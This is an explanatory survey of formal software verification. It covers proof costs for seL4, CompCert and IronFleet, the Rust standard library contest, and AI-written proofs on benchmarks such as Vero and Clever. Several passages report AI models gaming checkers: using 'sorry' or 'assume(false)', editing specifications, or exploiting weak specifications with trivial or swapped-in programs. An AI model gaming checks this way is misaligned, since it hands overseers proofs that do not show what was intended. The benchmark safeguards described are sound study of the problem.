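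Csmith tested verified and unverified compilers in the same way, so its results are good evidence that proof made a difference. The other compilers had errors in their optimizers, which are intricate and hard to test, and CompCert's proof covered that part of the compiler.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. In such systems, several computers cooperate over a network that may delay or lose messages. The researchers found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results, and some undermined the verification itself. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

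Most of the bugs were where verified code meets unverified code, for instance where a system sends messages or saves data to disk. Lean's runtime bug was also at such a boundary, where a Lean program reads a file. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for these boundaries that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

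## How does the cost of proof grow with the program?

Férée and colleagues needed about 2,600 lines of definitions and proofs for diff. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, has about 165,000 lines. The seL4 developers recorded how long each part took, and researchers later measured the proof, so much of the evidence about how proof effort grows with the program comes from seL4.

### Large systems verified by hand

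An operating-system kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine everything else on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, which manages memory, running programs and the messages between them, and leaves most other jobs, such as device drivers, to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe in *seL4* how they used Isabelle to prove that the kernel's C code always follows its specification.

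The seL4 proof has two steps. The abstract specification describes the effect of each request that a program can make to the kernel. The executable specification, which a tool generated from a Haskell prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. One proof shows that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows, and the other shows that the C code does only what the executable specification allows. The original theorem assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. According to the seL4 project, the proofs now cover the binary code on ARM and RISC-V processors, and they also show that nobody can change or read data without permission.

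CompCert, the compiler that did well in the Csmith tests, translates a large subset of C into assembly code. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes its main theorem, that the compiled program behaves like the source program. CakeML's compiler has a similar theorem.

IronFleet consists of two distributed systems verified with Dafny. IronRSL keeps copies of a service on several machines so that it survives if some of them fail, and IronKV stores data under keys across several machines. The theorems show that each system behaves like a simple program on one reliable machine, and that it eventually makes progress if the network meets certain conditions.

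| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 of C, of which 7,500 verified | 165,000 | 11, plus 9 for tools and libraries | C code follows the specification |
| CompCert | Part of the next figure | 50,000, including the compiler | 4 | Assembly code behaves as the C source does |
| IronFleet | 5,114 | 39,253 | 3.7, including the method | Behaves like one reliable machine; makes progress |

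The CompCert figures come from Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011). He wrote the compiler in Coq, so the 50,000 lines contain both the program and its proof. The two are also hard to count separately in Project Everest, a collaboration between Microsoft Research, the French institute Inria and others. Its researchers wrote cryptographic code in F*, a language in which the program and its proof are in the same files, and then used a tool to generate C. They proved that the code computes the right function, is memory-safe, and doesn't let secret data determine its branches or the memory addresses it uses. The last property guards against the kind of timing attack that de Moura describes.

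Even for a single system, the numbers depend on what one includes. IronFleet has 3.6 lines of proof per line of code counting only the proofs about the implementation, and 7.7 counting the proofs about the protocols as well. The often-quoted totals of 200,000 lines and 20 person-years for seL4 include general libraries, tools and automatically generated proofs. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the whole project, including the design of the kernel, at about 25 person-years.

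*Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (Gernot Heiser, 2025) calls the ratio of proof to code meaningless. Heiser is one of the developers of seL4, which scores poorly on that ratio, but his reasoning doesn't depend on seL4. If someone strengthens a sorting program's specification to require that the output be a permutation of the input, the proof gets longer while the code stays the same. A low ratio may therefore reflect a weak theorem rather than an efficient method.

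### Why some programs cost more than others

The size of the specification matters because each requirement needs a proof. In IronRSL, the proof that the protocol gives correct results has 3,379 lines, and the proof that it makes progress has 7,869. But two specifications of similar length can need very different amounts of proof. Heiser lists 1,700 lines of specification and 24,000 lines of proof for SeKVM, a verified system for running virtual machines, and 1,400 lines of specification and 95,000 lines of proof for the kernel CertiKOS.

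Shared state adds work to a proof because any part of the program may damage data that another part relies on. Suppose a kernel keeps its waiting programs in a doubly linked list, in which each element points to the next one and the previous one. The functions that use the list need an invariant, a condition that must hold whenever they start. Here the invariant is that if A points forward to B, then B points back to A. Klein and colleagues had to prove such invariants for the whole kernel, including functions that don't use the list, because a stray write anywhere could break the list. The proof must also allow for moments when the invariant is false, such as halfway through adding an element.

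The hardest invariants in seL4 concern the way the kernel works as a whole. One example involves capabilities, tokens that give a program permission to use an object in memory. Before the kernel reuses a region of memory, nothing in the system may still refer to an object there. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the kernel checks only whether anyone has derived further capabilities from the capability for that region. In simplified form, the check is safe because of these invariants:

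- Every object that contains references has a capability pointing to it.
- Every capability for an object in the region derives from the capability for the region.
- If one object refers to another, the second also leads back to the first.

If the region's capability has no descendants, the second invariant implies that no capability points to an object in the region. The first then implies that the objects there contain no references. The third requires any object referred to from elsewhere to contain a reference back, so nothing elsewhere refers to these objects. The kernel can therefore reuse the memory after one quick check, but every operation in the kernel must preserve all the invariants that make this check sufficient.

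Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants. The step from the abstract to the executable specification took eight person-years, and 80% of that effort went into invariants. The step down to C took less than three person-years, partly because the team could rely on invariants it had already proved.

Concurrency multiplies the possible orders of events. Two activities of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and an invariant may fail in only one of them. seL4's designers avoided most of this problem by running the verified version on a single processor, keeping interrupts mostly off while the kernel is working, and checking for them at a few chosen points.

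A distributed system can't avoid concurrency, because its machines run at the same time. In IronFleet's programs, a machine must receive all of a turn's messages before it sends any. This rule lets the proof treat each turn as a single uninterrupted step, because if two machines' turns overlap, the events can be reordered to separate the turns without changing what either machine sees. Dafny checked that the code follows the rule, but IronFleet's developers justified the reordering by hand.

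### A study of 15,018 lemmas

Proof effort might grow faster than the program because someone has to show that every operation preserves every invariant. A system with 10 operations and 10 invariants needs 100 of these proofs, and doubling both numbers raises the count to 400. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, looked for this pattern in about 215,000 lines of Isabelle proofs from four parts of the seL4 proofs and two other large software proofs in a public archive.

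In *Automation for Proof Engineering*, Matichuk (2018) explains that the size of a statement is the number of different definitions needed to express it, including the definitions those definitions use. The size of its proof is the number of lines needed to state and prove it, including the lemmas it relies on from the same project. For each project, the researchers fitted a quadratic curve to the sizes of all its lemmas.

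This measure can exaggerate the size of a statement. For example, "The kernel is in a valid state or it isn't" is true whatever "valid" means, but its size includes the whole definition of a valid state. So the researchers also calculated an "idealised" size, which leaves out definitions that the proof never uses. The table gives R² for both measures. An R² of 1 means the curve fits perfectly, and 0 means it explains none of the variation in proof size.

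| Proof | Lemmas | Idealised size of main theorem | Lines of proof | R², full size | R², idealised size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4: abstract invariants | 2,790 | 949 | 32,214 | 0.845 | 0.937 |
| seL4: abstract to executable specification | 4,143 | 1,746 | 67,856 | 0.724 | 0.799 |
| seL4: access control | 724 | 1,083 | 8,116 | 0.735 | 0.889 |
| seL4: information flow | 1,665 | 1,323 | 19,579 | 0.154 | 0.730 |
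| JinjaThreads | 5,215 | 453 | 39,821 | 0.457 | 0.694 |
| SAT solver | 481 | 57 | 21,788 | 0.798 | 0.802 |

For the abstract invariants, the fitted curve for a statement of idealised size x is:

`lines of proof = 0.04325x² − 4.399x + 100.4`

For the main theorem, with x = 949, the formula gives about 34,900 lines, 8% more than the actual number. For a statement twice that size, it gives about 147,600 lines, or 4.2 times as many.

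The study supports faster-than-linear growth in proof size within each project, but it gives no general formula. The coefficients differ enormously between projects, so the SAT solver's main theorem needed more than 20,000 lines of proof although it depends on only 57 definitions. For information flow, the curve based on full size explains almost none of the variation and bends slightly downwards. The idealised measure fits much better, but nobody can calculate it until the proof is finished, so it can't help managers plan a project. The 15,018 data points also aren't independent, since the size of a large proof includes the sizes of the smaller proofs it uses.

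Matichuk points out that no formula could predict proof effort for every program. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. A programmer could turn it into a verification problem with a short program that checks the equation for any numbers it receives. At the other extreme, a program might have 100,000 complicated lines that never run.

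The study measured lines, not working time, and relies on *Productivity for proof engineering*, by Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, to relate the two. That paper examined nine projects and found that effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of lines of proof. If both results hold, doubling a specification roughly quadruples the work.

### From seL4 to GNU grep and Linux

A rough size comparison shows why it matters how fast proof effort grows with program size. The seL4 proof took 11 person-years for 7,500 verified lines of C. GNU grep has roughly 10,000 lines, including its main matching code, which is about a third more than seL4's verified code. Linux has roughly 40 million lines, including drivers, comments and blank lines, which is about 5,300 times as many as seL4's verified code.

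If proof effort grows linearly, the estimate is 11 person-years multiplied by these factors, or by their squares if it grows quadratically. The quadratic estimate also assumes that a specification grows in proportion to the code.

| Program | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|
| GNU grep | 15 person-years | 20 person-years |
| Linux | 59,000 person-years | 310 million person-years |

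The choice of curve makes little difference to the estimate for grep, because grep and seL4 are similar in size. For Linux, the estimates differ by a factor of more than 5,000, so they depend almost entirely on which curve is assumed.

Neither column is a forecast for grep, which would probably take less work to verify than a kernel of the same size, because it reads its input from beginning to end and has few data structures that the rest of the program depends on. But someone would first have to specify its options, language settings and back-references.

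Some of the differences between Linux and seL4 would make Linux harder to verify, and others would make it easier. Linux runs on many processors at once, which the seL4 proof did not cover, and it has no complete formal specification. But much of it consists of drivers for different devices, which have little to do with one another, so it is unreasonable to treat all 40 million lines as one tangled program, as the quadratic calculation does. The calculation also goes far beyond the data, since the largest statement in the study depended on about 2,400 definitions.

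Experience and better tools also lower the starting figure. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years instead of 11, and AI systems now write many proofs that people once wrote by hand.

### Dividing a system into parts

If the effort of a proof grows with the square of the specification's size, dividing the system into independent modules saves work. A specification of 1,000 units would take 1,000² = 1,000,000 units of effort, while ten modules of 100 units each would take 10 × 100² = 100,000, a tenth as much. Heiser makes this argument in general form and warns that it is greatly simplified. The modules' specifications usually add up to more than the specification of the whole system, and someone also has to prove that the modules work correctly together.

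A compiler divides naturally into parts that can be verified separately. CompCert, like CakeML's compiler, translates a program in a series of passes through intermediate languages. If every pass preserves the program's behaviour, so does the whole series. The proof for the pass that assigns registers doesn't need to cover how the compiler handled the original loops.

IronFleet proves separately that the protocol works and that the program on each machine follows it. The first set of proofs leaves out the details of the code, and the second leaves out what the other machines are doing.

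Its developers also saved work by proving general libraries. They first spent a person-month on verified code for converting IronRSL's messages to and from bytes, but little of it would have been useful elsewhere. They then spent several weeks on a general version, after which the part specific to IronRSL took two hours and the part for IronKV took less.

Heiser doubts that the same approach would make seL4 much easier to verify, because in seL4 "almost everything is connected to everything else". seL4 is a microkernel, so its designers had already used modularity to move everything separable out of the kernel. For example, ordinary programs decide how to allocate memory, so the kernel's proof only has to show that the allocation mechanism works.

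### Repairing proofs after a change

A proof applies to one version of a program. When a programmer changes the code, the proof assistant rechecks the proof, and someone must repair any step that fails. *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) describes change as inevitable and proof repair as an additional cost.

How much work a change causes depends more on which invariants it affects than on how many lines it has. Klein and colleagues report these cases:

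- **Local optimizations.** The effort was always low and roughly in proportion to the size of the change.
- **A system call that combines several existing ones.** It took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify.
- **Interrupts, page tables and address spaces.** These features took several person-months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. They needed many new invariants, which the existing operations also had to preserve.
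- **Reply capabilities.** These single-use tokens let a program answer a message. They changed less than 5% of the code, but verifying them took about one person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

Reply capabilities took a lot of work to verify because they contradicted assumptions throughout the proof. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under controlled circumstances. Now it did so whenever a message arrived, and some conditions the old proofs relied on turned out to be false. The team had to change several invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

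Better tools can reduce the amount of proof text that needs repair. Matichuk developed Eisbach, an extension of Isabelle that lets people define a series of proof commands once, as a reusable method, instead of repeating it in hundreds of proofs. He used such methods to shorten existing seL4 proofs. Verification also saves some maintenance, since a verified kernel doesn't need fixes for implementation bugs that the theorem rules out.

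### Checking a narrower property on far more code

The Rust standard library is far larger than the systems above, with about 34,000 functions, and it has a new release every six weeks. Rust's compiler prevents most memory errors, but programmers can mark code as "unsafe" to do things that the compiler can't check. In November 2024, when Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation launched a contest to verify the library, the Foundation counted about 7,500 unsafe functions.

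The contest offers rewards for proving memory safety and the absence of some other kinds of undefined behaviour (operations whose results the language doesn't guarantee). It doesn't require proofs of full functional correctness. The contest's guide, *Verify Rust Standard Library Effort*, lists the lack of a specification as the first difficulty. *Lessons Learned So Far From Verifying the Rust Standard Library (work-in-progress)* (2025) adds that there is no real consensus on what functional correctness should cover.

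At first, people wrote most of the proofs for the Rust standard library by hand. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026), contributors produced 725 harnesses for a tool called Kani. A harness is a small piece of code that calls a function with arbitrary inputs, and Kani checks whether any of those inputs could cause a forbidden operation. Contributors also wrote more than 50 proofs with VeriFast, which is better suited to complicated pointer structures. Growth in handwritten contracts levelled off around October 2025, when they covered only a small part of the library.

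Amazon's Kani team then built Autoharness, which generates harnesses automatically. It produced 16,748 harnesses, and Kani verified 11,970. Kani's built-in list of forbidden operations does not grow with the library, whereas adding features to seL4 introduced new invariants that the whole kernel had to preserve.

The details justify a more cautious description than the one in the RustConf (2026) conference programme, which calls more than 11,000 functions "machine-proved free of key memory-safety violations". For about 10,200 safe functions, Kani also followed every call into unsafe code, which gives real assurance. But some unsafe functions passed without any stated conditions for calling them, and the Rust Foundation regards those results as useful for deciding where to look next, not as complete safety proofs. Only 989 functions, about 3% of the library, have proofs against full contracts,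 with conditions on both input and output.

The effort has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, but it did uncover an incorrect result from one operation that shifts several numbers at once, missing "unsafe" labels, and documentation errors. The absence of serious bugs suggests that earlier testing worked well, so the proofs have so far mainly confirmed that the code is safe.

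Some code is still hard to check automatically. Autoharness skips more than 9,600 generic functions, which work with many types of data, because Kani can only check them for one type at a time. Linked lists needed a handwritten VeriFast proof, which directly covers 19 functions and implies the safety of five more. Nobody has yet solved the contest's challenges on atomic types and `Arc`, which let several threads share data. Even a proof of memory safety has to account for everything other threads might do.

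## How far has AI lowered the cost of proof?

People took 11 person-years to write seL4's 165,000 lines of proof, largely by hand. Language models can now write many proofs of this kind. How much work they save depends on what a person has already supplied, which can range from only an English description to the specification, the program and the main lemmas.

### Generate, check, retry

Vericoding means having an AI system write both a program and a machine-checked proof that it meets a given formal specification. Bursuc and colleagues contrast it with "vibe coding", in which a model writes a program from an informal description and nobody proves anything about it. One of their Lean tasks is to add two binary numbers, stored as lists of digits with the smallest digit first. For any two valid inputs, the specification has two requirements:

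- Every digit of the result is 0 or 1.
- The value of the result is the sum of the values of the inputs.

The file has placeholders for the program and the proof. The model fills them in, a script inserts its text into the original file, and Lean checks the result. If Lean rejects it, the model receives the error messages and tries again. Bursuc and colleagues allowed ten attempts for tasks on large numbers, like this one, and five for the rest.

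Lean rejects a model's proof if it cites a lemma that doesn't exist or relies on a false intermediate step, since a false step has no valid proof. Such mistakes only waste an attempt, but they are very common. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on systems code written in Rust. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 3% of the tasks on its first attempt, but 81% by running the verifier repeatedly.

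Lean checks that a program meets its specification but can't check that the specification is right, so a mistake in the specification triggers no error message. Suppose the specification for the binary task had left out the first requirement. A program could then add 3 and 1 and return a list with the single "digit" 4. The value of that list is 4, so the theorem would be true and Lean would accept the proof.

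The loop also needs protection against models that change the task. The commands `sorry` in Lean and `assume(false)` in Verus make the checker accept a claim without proof, and a model could also try to replace a requirement with "true". Bursuc and colleagues reject answers with such patterns and don't let models edit the specification. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, also checks for answers in which the code that runs differs from the code that the theorem describes. For the strongest model tested, 14% of the unproved specifications failed because the grader rejected the answer as cheating.

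### The 2025 vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They removed defective ones and tested nine general-purpose models, which had no special training, on more than 2,000 tasks in each language. They reported a further 4,006 Lean tasks separately because those tasks had weaker specifications.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
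|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

The benchmark's best-known figures are those in the middle column. A programmer with access to only one model would have solved considerably fewer tasks.

Dafny's solver finds many proof steps by itself, and Dafny's integers have no size limit. In Verus, the model must also prove that no calculation exceeds the range of a machine integer. Bursuc and colleagues think the low Lean score is mostly due to training, because the models' training data contained far more Lean mathematics than Lean programs. A person working in Lean also sees the remaining goals after every step, whereas the models got feedback only once per attempt.

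Models were already much better at a narrower task. DafnyBench gives the model 782 finished programs with specifications, and the model only has to add the hints the verifier needs. The best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in the 2025 tests.

Bursuc and colleagues also read five randomly chosen successful answers for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the model had proved something other than what the task's author intended. The models hadn't cheated, because the specifications allowed the trivial programs they wrote.

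### The same tasks with better tools

Yao (2026), a master's student at MIT, repeated part of the experiment in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, using 423 of the Lean tasks, chosen for the quality of their sources. With the original procedure and no separate reasoning step, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, little more than the 22.5% that GPT-5 had solved on the same tasks a year earlier.

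Yao then let the model reason before answering, keep the whole conversation between attempts, and search mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics. The same model did far better:

| Procedure | Tasks solved by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Original, five attempts | 24.6% |
| With tools, 10 model calls | 60.3% |
| With tools, 20 model calls | 79.7% |
| With tools, 30 model calls | 89.6% |
| With tools, 50 model calls | 95.0% |

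Extra attempts don't explain the jump to 60.3%. Within ten calls, GPT-5.4 submitted only about 3.5 answers to Lean on average and used most of its effort on about 17 searches. At list prices, this run cost about $65, or 15 cents per task, assuming the provider charges nothing for rereading earlier text.

Allowing more calls helped most on the 62 large-number tasks. GPT-5.4 had solved 12 of them after ten calls, 20 after twenty and 54 after fifty, so a benchmark that stops early can badly underestimate a model. The benefit varied by model, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini solved only 11 of these tasks in fifty calls.

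The 423 tasks include all 189 from *VERINA*, an earlier Lean benchmark on which OpenAI's o3 had a proof success rate of 4.9%. Yao's version of GPT-5.4 solved 96.3% of them, though under different rules. Yao concludes that current models have nearly exhausted the benchmark. But the score counts every proof that Lean accepted, and the other 234 tasks were machine-translated, which Bursuc and colleagues had found can introduce faulty specifications.

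More elaborate systems did not always help. Yao built a system in which a parent agent chose strategies and had subagents try them, and it solved 68% of the tasks in fifty calls. Yang and colleagues used a planner to direct more than 16 specialized agents, which raised the score of the weak model o4-mini from 17% to 41% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 81% to 67%.

### When the model has to write the specification

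Clever is a Lean benchmark of 161 short programming problems, each described in English. For each problem, a model must write a specification and prove that it is equivalent to a reference specification, then write a program and prove it correct. In the original evaluation, no system completed every step for more than one problem.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tried three newer coding agents: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5. Claude Code did best, solving 59 problems under the benchmark's own rules.

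Much of the remaining gap came from flaws in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be faulty, and the Clever team reviewed and accepted every finding. In 15 of them, the reference required that "the input is valid and the output is correct" when it should have required that "if the input is valid, the output is correct". No program can satisfy the faulty version, since no program can make an invalid input valid. Two other problems depended on open questions in mathematics, one of them the Collatz conjecture. For 13 more, the English description had several reasonable readings, and the agents never chose the one in the reference.

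On the 78 problems with a sound reference, GPT-5.4 proved 72 programs correct and Claude Code proved 70. When the agents could use their own specifications, Claude Code succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible problems. Lean checked the proofs, and the benchmark's creators confirmed the faults in the references. The second result is less certain because the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid, with an inspection by Sosso and colleagues.

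*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower numbers. Agents receive a Python program and have to produce a Lean version with tests, theorems and proofs. The benchmark has 884 tasks, and the main scores come from 176 Lean files. Codex scored 0.29, Claude Code 0.22, and Leanstral, a model specialized in Lean, 0.10.

A score of 0.29 doesn't mean that Codex solved 29% of the tasks. The score is the cube root of the product of three averages:

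| Measure | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Files that Lean can read without errors | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Share of the agent's own theorems that it proved | 0.237 | 0.114 |
| Estimated match with the reference theorems | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| Combined score | 0.289 | 0.224 |

GPT-5.4 also solved 95% of Yao's tasks. In VeriBench it had to choose what to prove, and its choices scored low. Miranda and colleagues infer that stating the right theorems is at least as hard for agents as proving them.

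The match score only weakly supports that inference. Another language model assigns it, and Miranda and colleagues found a moderate correlation, 0.61, between a similar automatic judge and human raters. The Clever audit also shows that a theorem can differ from the reference and still be right. The second measure is more reliable because it depends on Lean. It points to a different weakness in Codex, which left more than three quarters of its own theorems unproved when given an hour per task.

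### From single functions to whole repositories

Results on short exercises are little evidence of how well AI can verify a program like seL4. Yang and colleagues took their 849 tasks from eight verified Rust projects, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a version of IronKV. In each task, the model receives the finished code and specification and must write the proof for one function. A task has 498 lines of specification on average, compared with 8 to 25 in earlier Verus benchmarks.

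Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the functions, at an average of 15 minutes and $13.65 each. Memorization can't explain this, because Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the functions in Atmosphere, an operating system that was not public when the models were trained. Models also finished 33 proofs that the human experts on an operating-system project had not yet completed.

The original developers wrote about 43 lines of proof per function, or 36,500 lines in all. At the seL4 team's speed of about 15,000 lines per person-year, that would take nearly two and a half person-years. Opus 4.5 attempted all the tasks for about $11,600. The comparison is rough because a line of Isabelle and a line of Verus take different amounts of work, and because people had already done much of the difficult thinking. They had designed the code, written the specifications and, for 460 of the functions, stated the helper lemmas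 that divide the proof into manageable steps.

When Yang and colleagues removed those lemmas, the success rate of Opus 4.5 on the 460 functions fell only from 92% to 87%, but the average cost rose to $52. The hardest project was a controller for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on a cluster of computers. Opus 4.5 proved 41% of that project's functions without the lemmas, at $96 each, and one failed attempt cost more than $500.

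Many of the failures on that project involved inductive invariants. Proving that a condition always holds often requires proving a stronger one, as in the proof of the regular-expression matcher, because knowing that the original condition holds at one step isn't enough to prove that it holds at the next. In a large system, the stronger condition may combine facts about many components and is hard to work out from the goal alone.

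AI-written proofs can also be harder to maintain. Sonnet 4.5's successful proofs had a median length of 24 lines, compared with 9 for the human versions, and many of the extra lines were unnecessary. If a later change to the program breaks such a proof, the person fixing it has more text to understand.

Vero tests whether a model can keep a whole project consistent. It has 43 Lean repositories with 2,705 specifications, based on real projects in Python, Dafny, Verus and Coq. The agent has to write every required function and prove every specification within 90 minutes. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 27 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, partly because it was often still writing proofs when the time ran out. On ten repositories, no agent succeeded, even when it was given finished code and had to write only the proofs.

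GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications. Its failures were concentrated in a few repositories, where many specifications depended on the same missing invariants. If the failures had been spread at random, it would have completed almost no repositories, because each has 63 specifications on average. In the completed repositories, around 70% of the proof text consisted of lemmas the agent had invented, and nearly all of these repositories reused a lemma for several specifications. Like seL4's developers, a successful agent had to find facts that hold throughout the program.

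### Why the scores disagree

The benchmarks give the models different starting material and define success differently:

| Test | What the model receives | Best result for one system | What affects the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 vericoding benchmark, Lean | Specification of a short program | 18% | Few attempts and no search tool |
| Yao's re-run | Specification of a short program | 95% | Up to 50 calls, with search |
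| Clever | English description | 59 of 161 | Half of the references are faulty |
| VeriBench | Python program | 0.29 (not a success rate) | Theorems must match a reference |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | Code, specification and lemma statements | 94% | Each function counts separately |
| Vero | Specifications for a whole repository | 27 of 43 | One missing proof fails the repository |

The high scores show that current models can usually prove a clear statement about a function if they have the right tools and enough time. None of these tests covers the whole job of choosing a system's specification, designing the program, proving it correct and keeping the proof up to date. Yang and colleagues say they have "no evidence" that models can divide a project-level goal into the right specifications for its parts. Vero also leaves out most concurrent systems, because their proofs are hard to move into Lean.

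### Mathematics and software

AI systems have advanced faster in formal mathematics than in program verification. According to Bursuc and colleagues, the specialized system Seed-Prover scored 99.6% on MiniF2F, a collection of competition problems, in August 2025, when general models still failed most Lean programming tasks. Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At 13 million lines, it is nearly 80 times the length of the seL4 proof.

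To know what those 13 million lines establish, a reader has to check a one-line statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms behind it. Mathematicians agree on what the statement means, and it will not change. The main theorem about seL4's invariants, by contrast, depends on 949 definitions, most of which make sense only to someone who knows the kernel. Mathematicians also have better libraries. Yang and colleagues count hundreds of thousands of lemmas in mathlib but only hundreds in Verus's standard library. The Fermat proof is therefore good evidence that AI systems can produce and organize enormous proofs, but weak evidence that they can verify an operating system.

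Anyone with the files can check such a proof by running Lean on it. The check doesn't show how long the work took or how much people helped, so claims about either usually depend on what the developer reports.

The same is true of lf-lean, a project in which the company Theorem used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean. Each translation comes with a machine-checked proof that it is equivalent to the original. A program generated the equivalence statements, so nobody had to write the specifications by hand. Theorem estimates that the project took two person-days instead of 2.75 person-years. However, the method needs a trusted original, which most new software doesn't have.

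Cryptographic code often has a published standard, which is close to a formal specification. Microsoft is rewriting parts of its cryptographic library SymCrypt in Rust and verifying them in Lean, using Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust into Lean. As with the DEFLATE format and lean-zip, someone still has to turn the standard into formal definitions and check those definitions.

### Is the specification now the bottleneck?

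In December 2025 Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argued that proofs were about to become much cheaper, and that they would be needed because people can't review the growing volume of AI-written code. Language models are also well suited to writing proofs, because a proof checker rejects any nonsense they invent. Programmers might eventually read AI-written code as rarely as they now read the machine code from a compiler. Kleppmann expected writing specifications to become the hard part, and thought AI could help with that too.

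The evidence since then supports him on individual proofs but is less encouraging about specifications. Half of Clever's reference specifications were faulty, even though people had written them carefully for problems that take a few lines of code. Proof attempts exposed only about half of the faulty ones. An unsatisfiable specification stops the proof, but one that is too weak makes the proof easier, and Claude Code proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty specifications. It also "proved" two pairs of specifications equivalent when no program could satisfy either specification in the pair.

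Models can exploit gaps in a specification without breaking any rule. In five cases in Vero, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. It then proved all 250 specifications, while agents that had to keep the original algorithms proved 201. The replacement programs were correct, but the specifications didn't cover speed. Training could make such behaviour more common. If a developer rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its answer, a trivial program that satisfies a weak specification gets the same reward as a useful one.

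Proofs can reveal some errors in specifications. Vero lets an agent submit a proof that no program can satisfy a specification, or that specifications contradict one another. Ye and colleagues corrected several mistakes this way. A specification that is too weak contains no contradiction, so this method can't detect it.

AI systems can still help people find weak specifications by comparing them with the English description. In the Clever audit, Sosso and colleagues marked 81 problems as faulty, 80 for their references and one for a helper definition. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 together flagged 77 of these, and also objected to 8 sound problems. That makes them useful for a second opinion, but the problems were short and came with a description. Someone reviewing a kernel specification has to know what the kernel's users need, which may not be written down.

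Cost is also still an obstacle. Yang and colleagues doubt that many developers would pay tens or hundreds of dollars to verify one function and then pay again after every edit. That objection may weaken as prices fall, but the work of deciding what a program should do will remain. The verification of CakeML's diff started from a short description in the POSIX standard, and most of the remaining work was the kind of proof that models now write well. Before an AI system could prove GNU grep correct, someone would have to settle the many questions its manual leaves open.

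## What can be proved about a neural network?

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies numbers from the previous layer by learned numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is relu(x), which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The inference code, the program that carries out these steps, is short and regular because it repeats a few operations many times. The network's output for a given input depends on the weights, and a large language model has billions of them.

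A training program, not a programmer, sets a network's weights, adjusting them all together in small steps to reduce the network's errors on examples. This makes a network much harder to reason about than grep. The proof of the derivative matcher could go through a regular expression part by part, because each part has its own meaning. A unit in the middle of a network combines the values of many other units, and nobody has stated what its own value should be. If training produces anything like the invariants that seL4's designers built into their kernel, there is no written statement of them to use in a proof.

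### Correct code and correct behaviour

The methods that worked for grep could also prove inference code correct. The theorem would be that, for every input and every set of weights, the program returns the output that the network's formula defines. That would rule out mistakes such as a matrix multiplication that skips the last row. But the theorem would also hold for a network with random weights, so it wouldn't show that the outputs are useful. Similarly, grep's theorem covers every pattern but can't show that the user typed the right one.

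Neural-network verification means proving that a network with given trained weights keeps its output within stated bounds for every input in a stated region. For an image classifier, the region might be all pictures that differ from a given photo by at most 1 in each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, and the proof would show that the network gives them all the same label. Researchers call this property local robustness. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one, the region contains about 10^1466 images, so testing them all is impossible.

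### Bounding a network's output

A network with one input and two relu units is enough to show the method:

`y = relu(x) + relu(-x)`, for x between −1 and 1

Suppose the claim is that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic computes a range for each step from the ranges of its inputs. Here relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the claim. The true range is 0 to 1, because y is the absolute value of x. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, so it includes the case where both are 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

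Splitting the region on the sign of x recovers the true range:

- If x is between 0 and 1, then relu(x) = x and relu(−x) = 0, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, then relu(x) = 0 and relu(−x) = −x, so y = −x, which also lies between 0 and 1.

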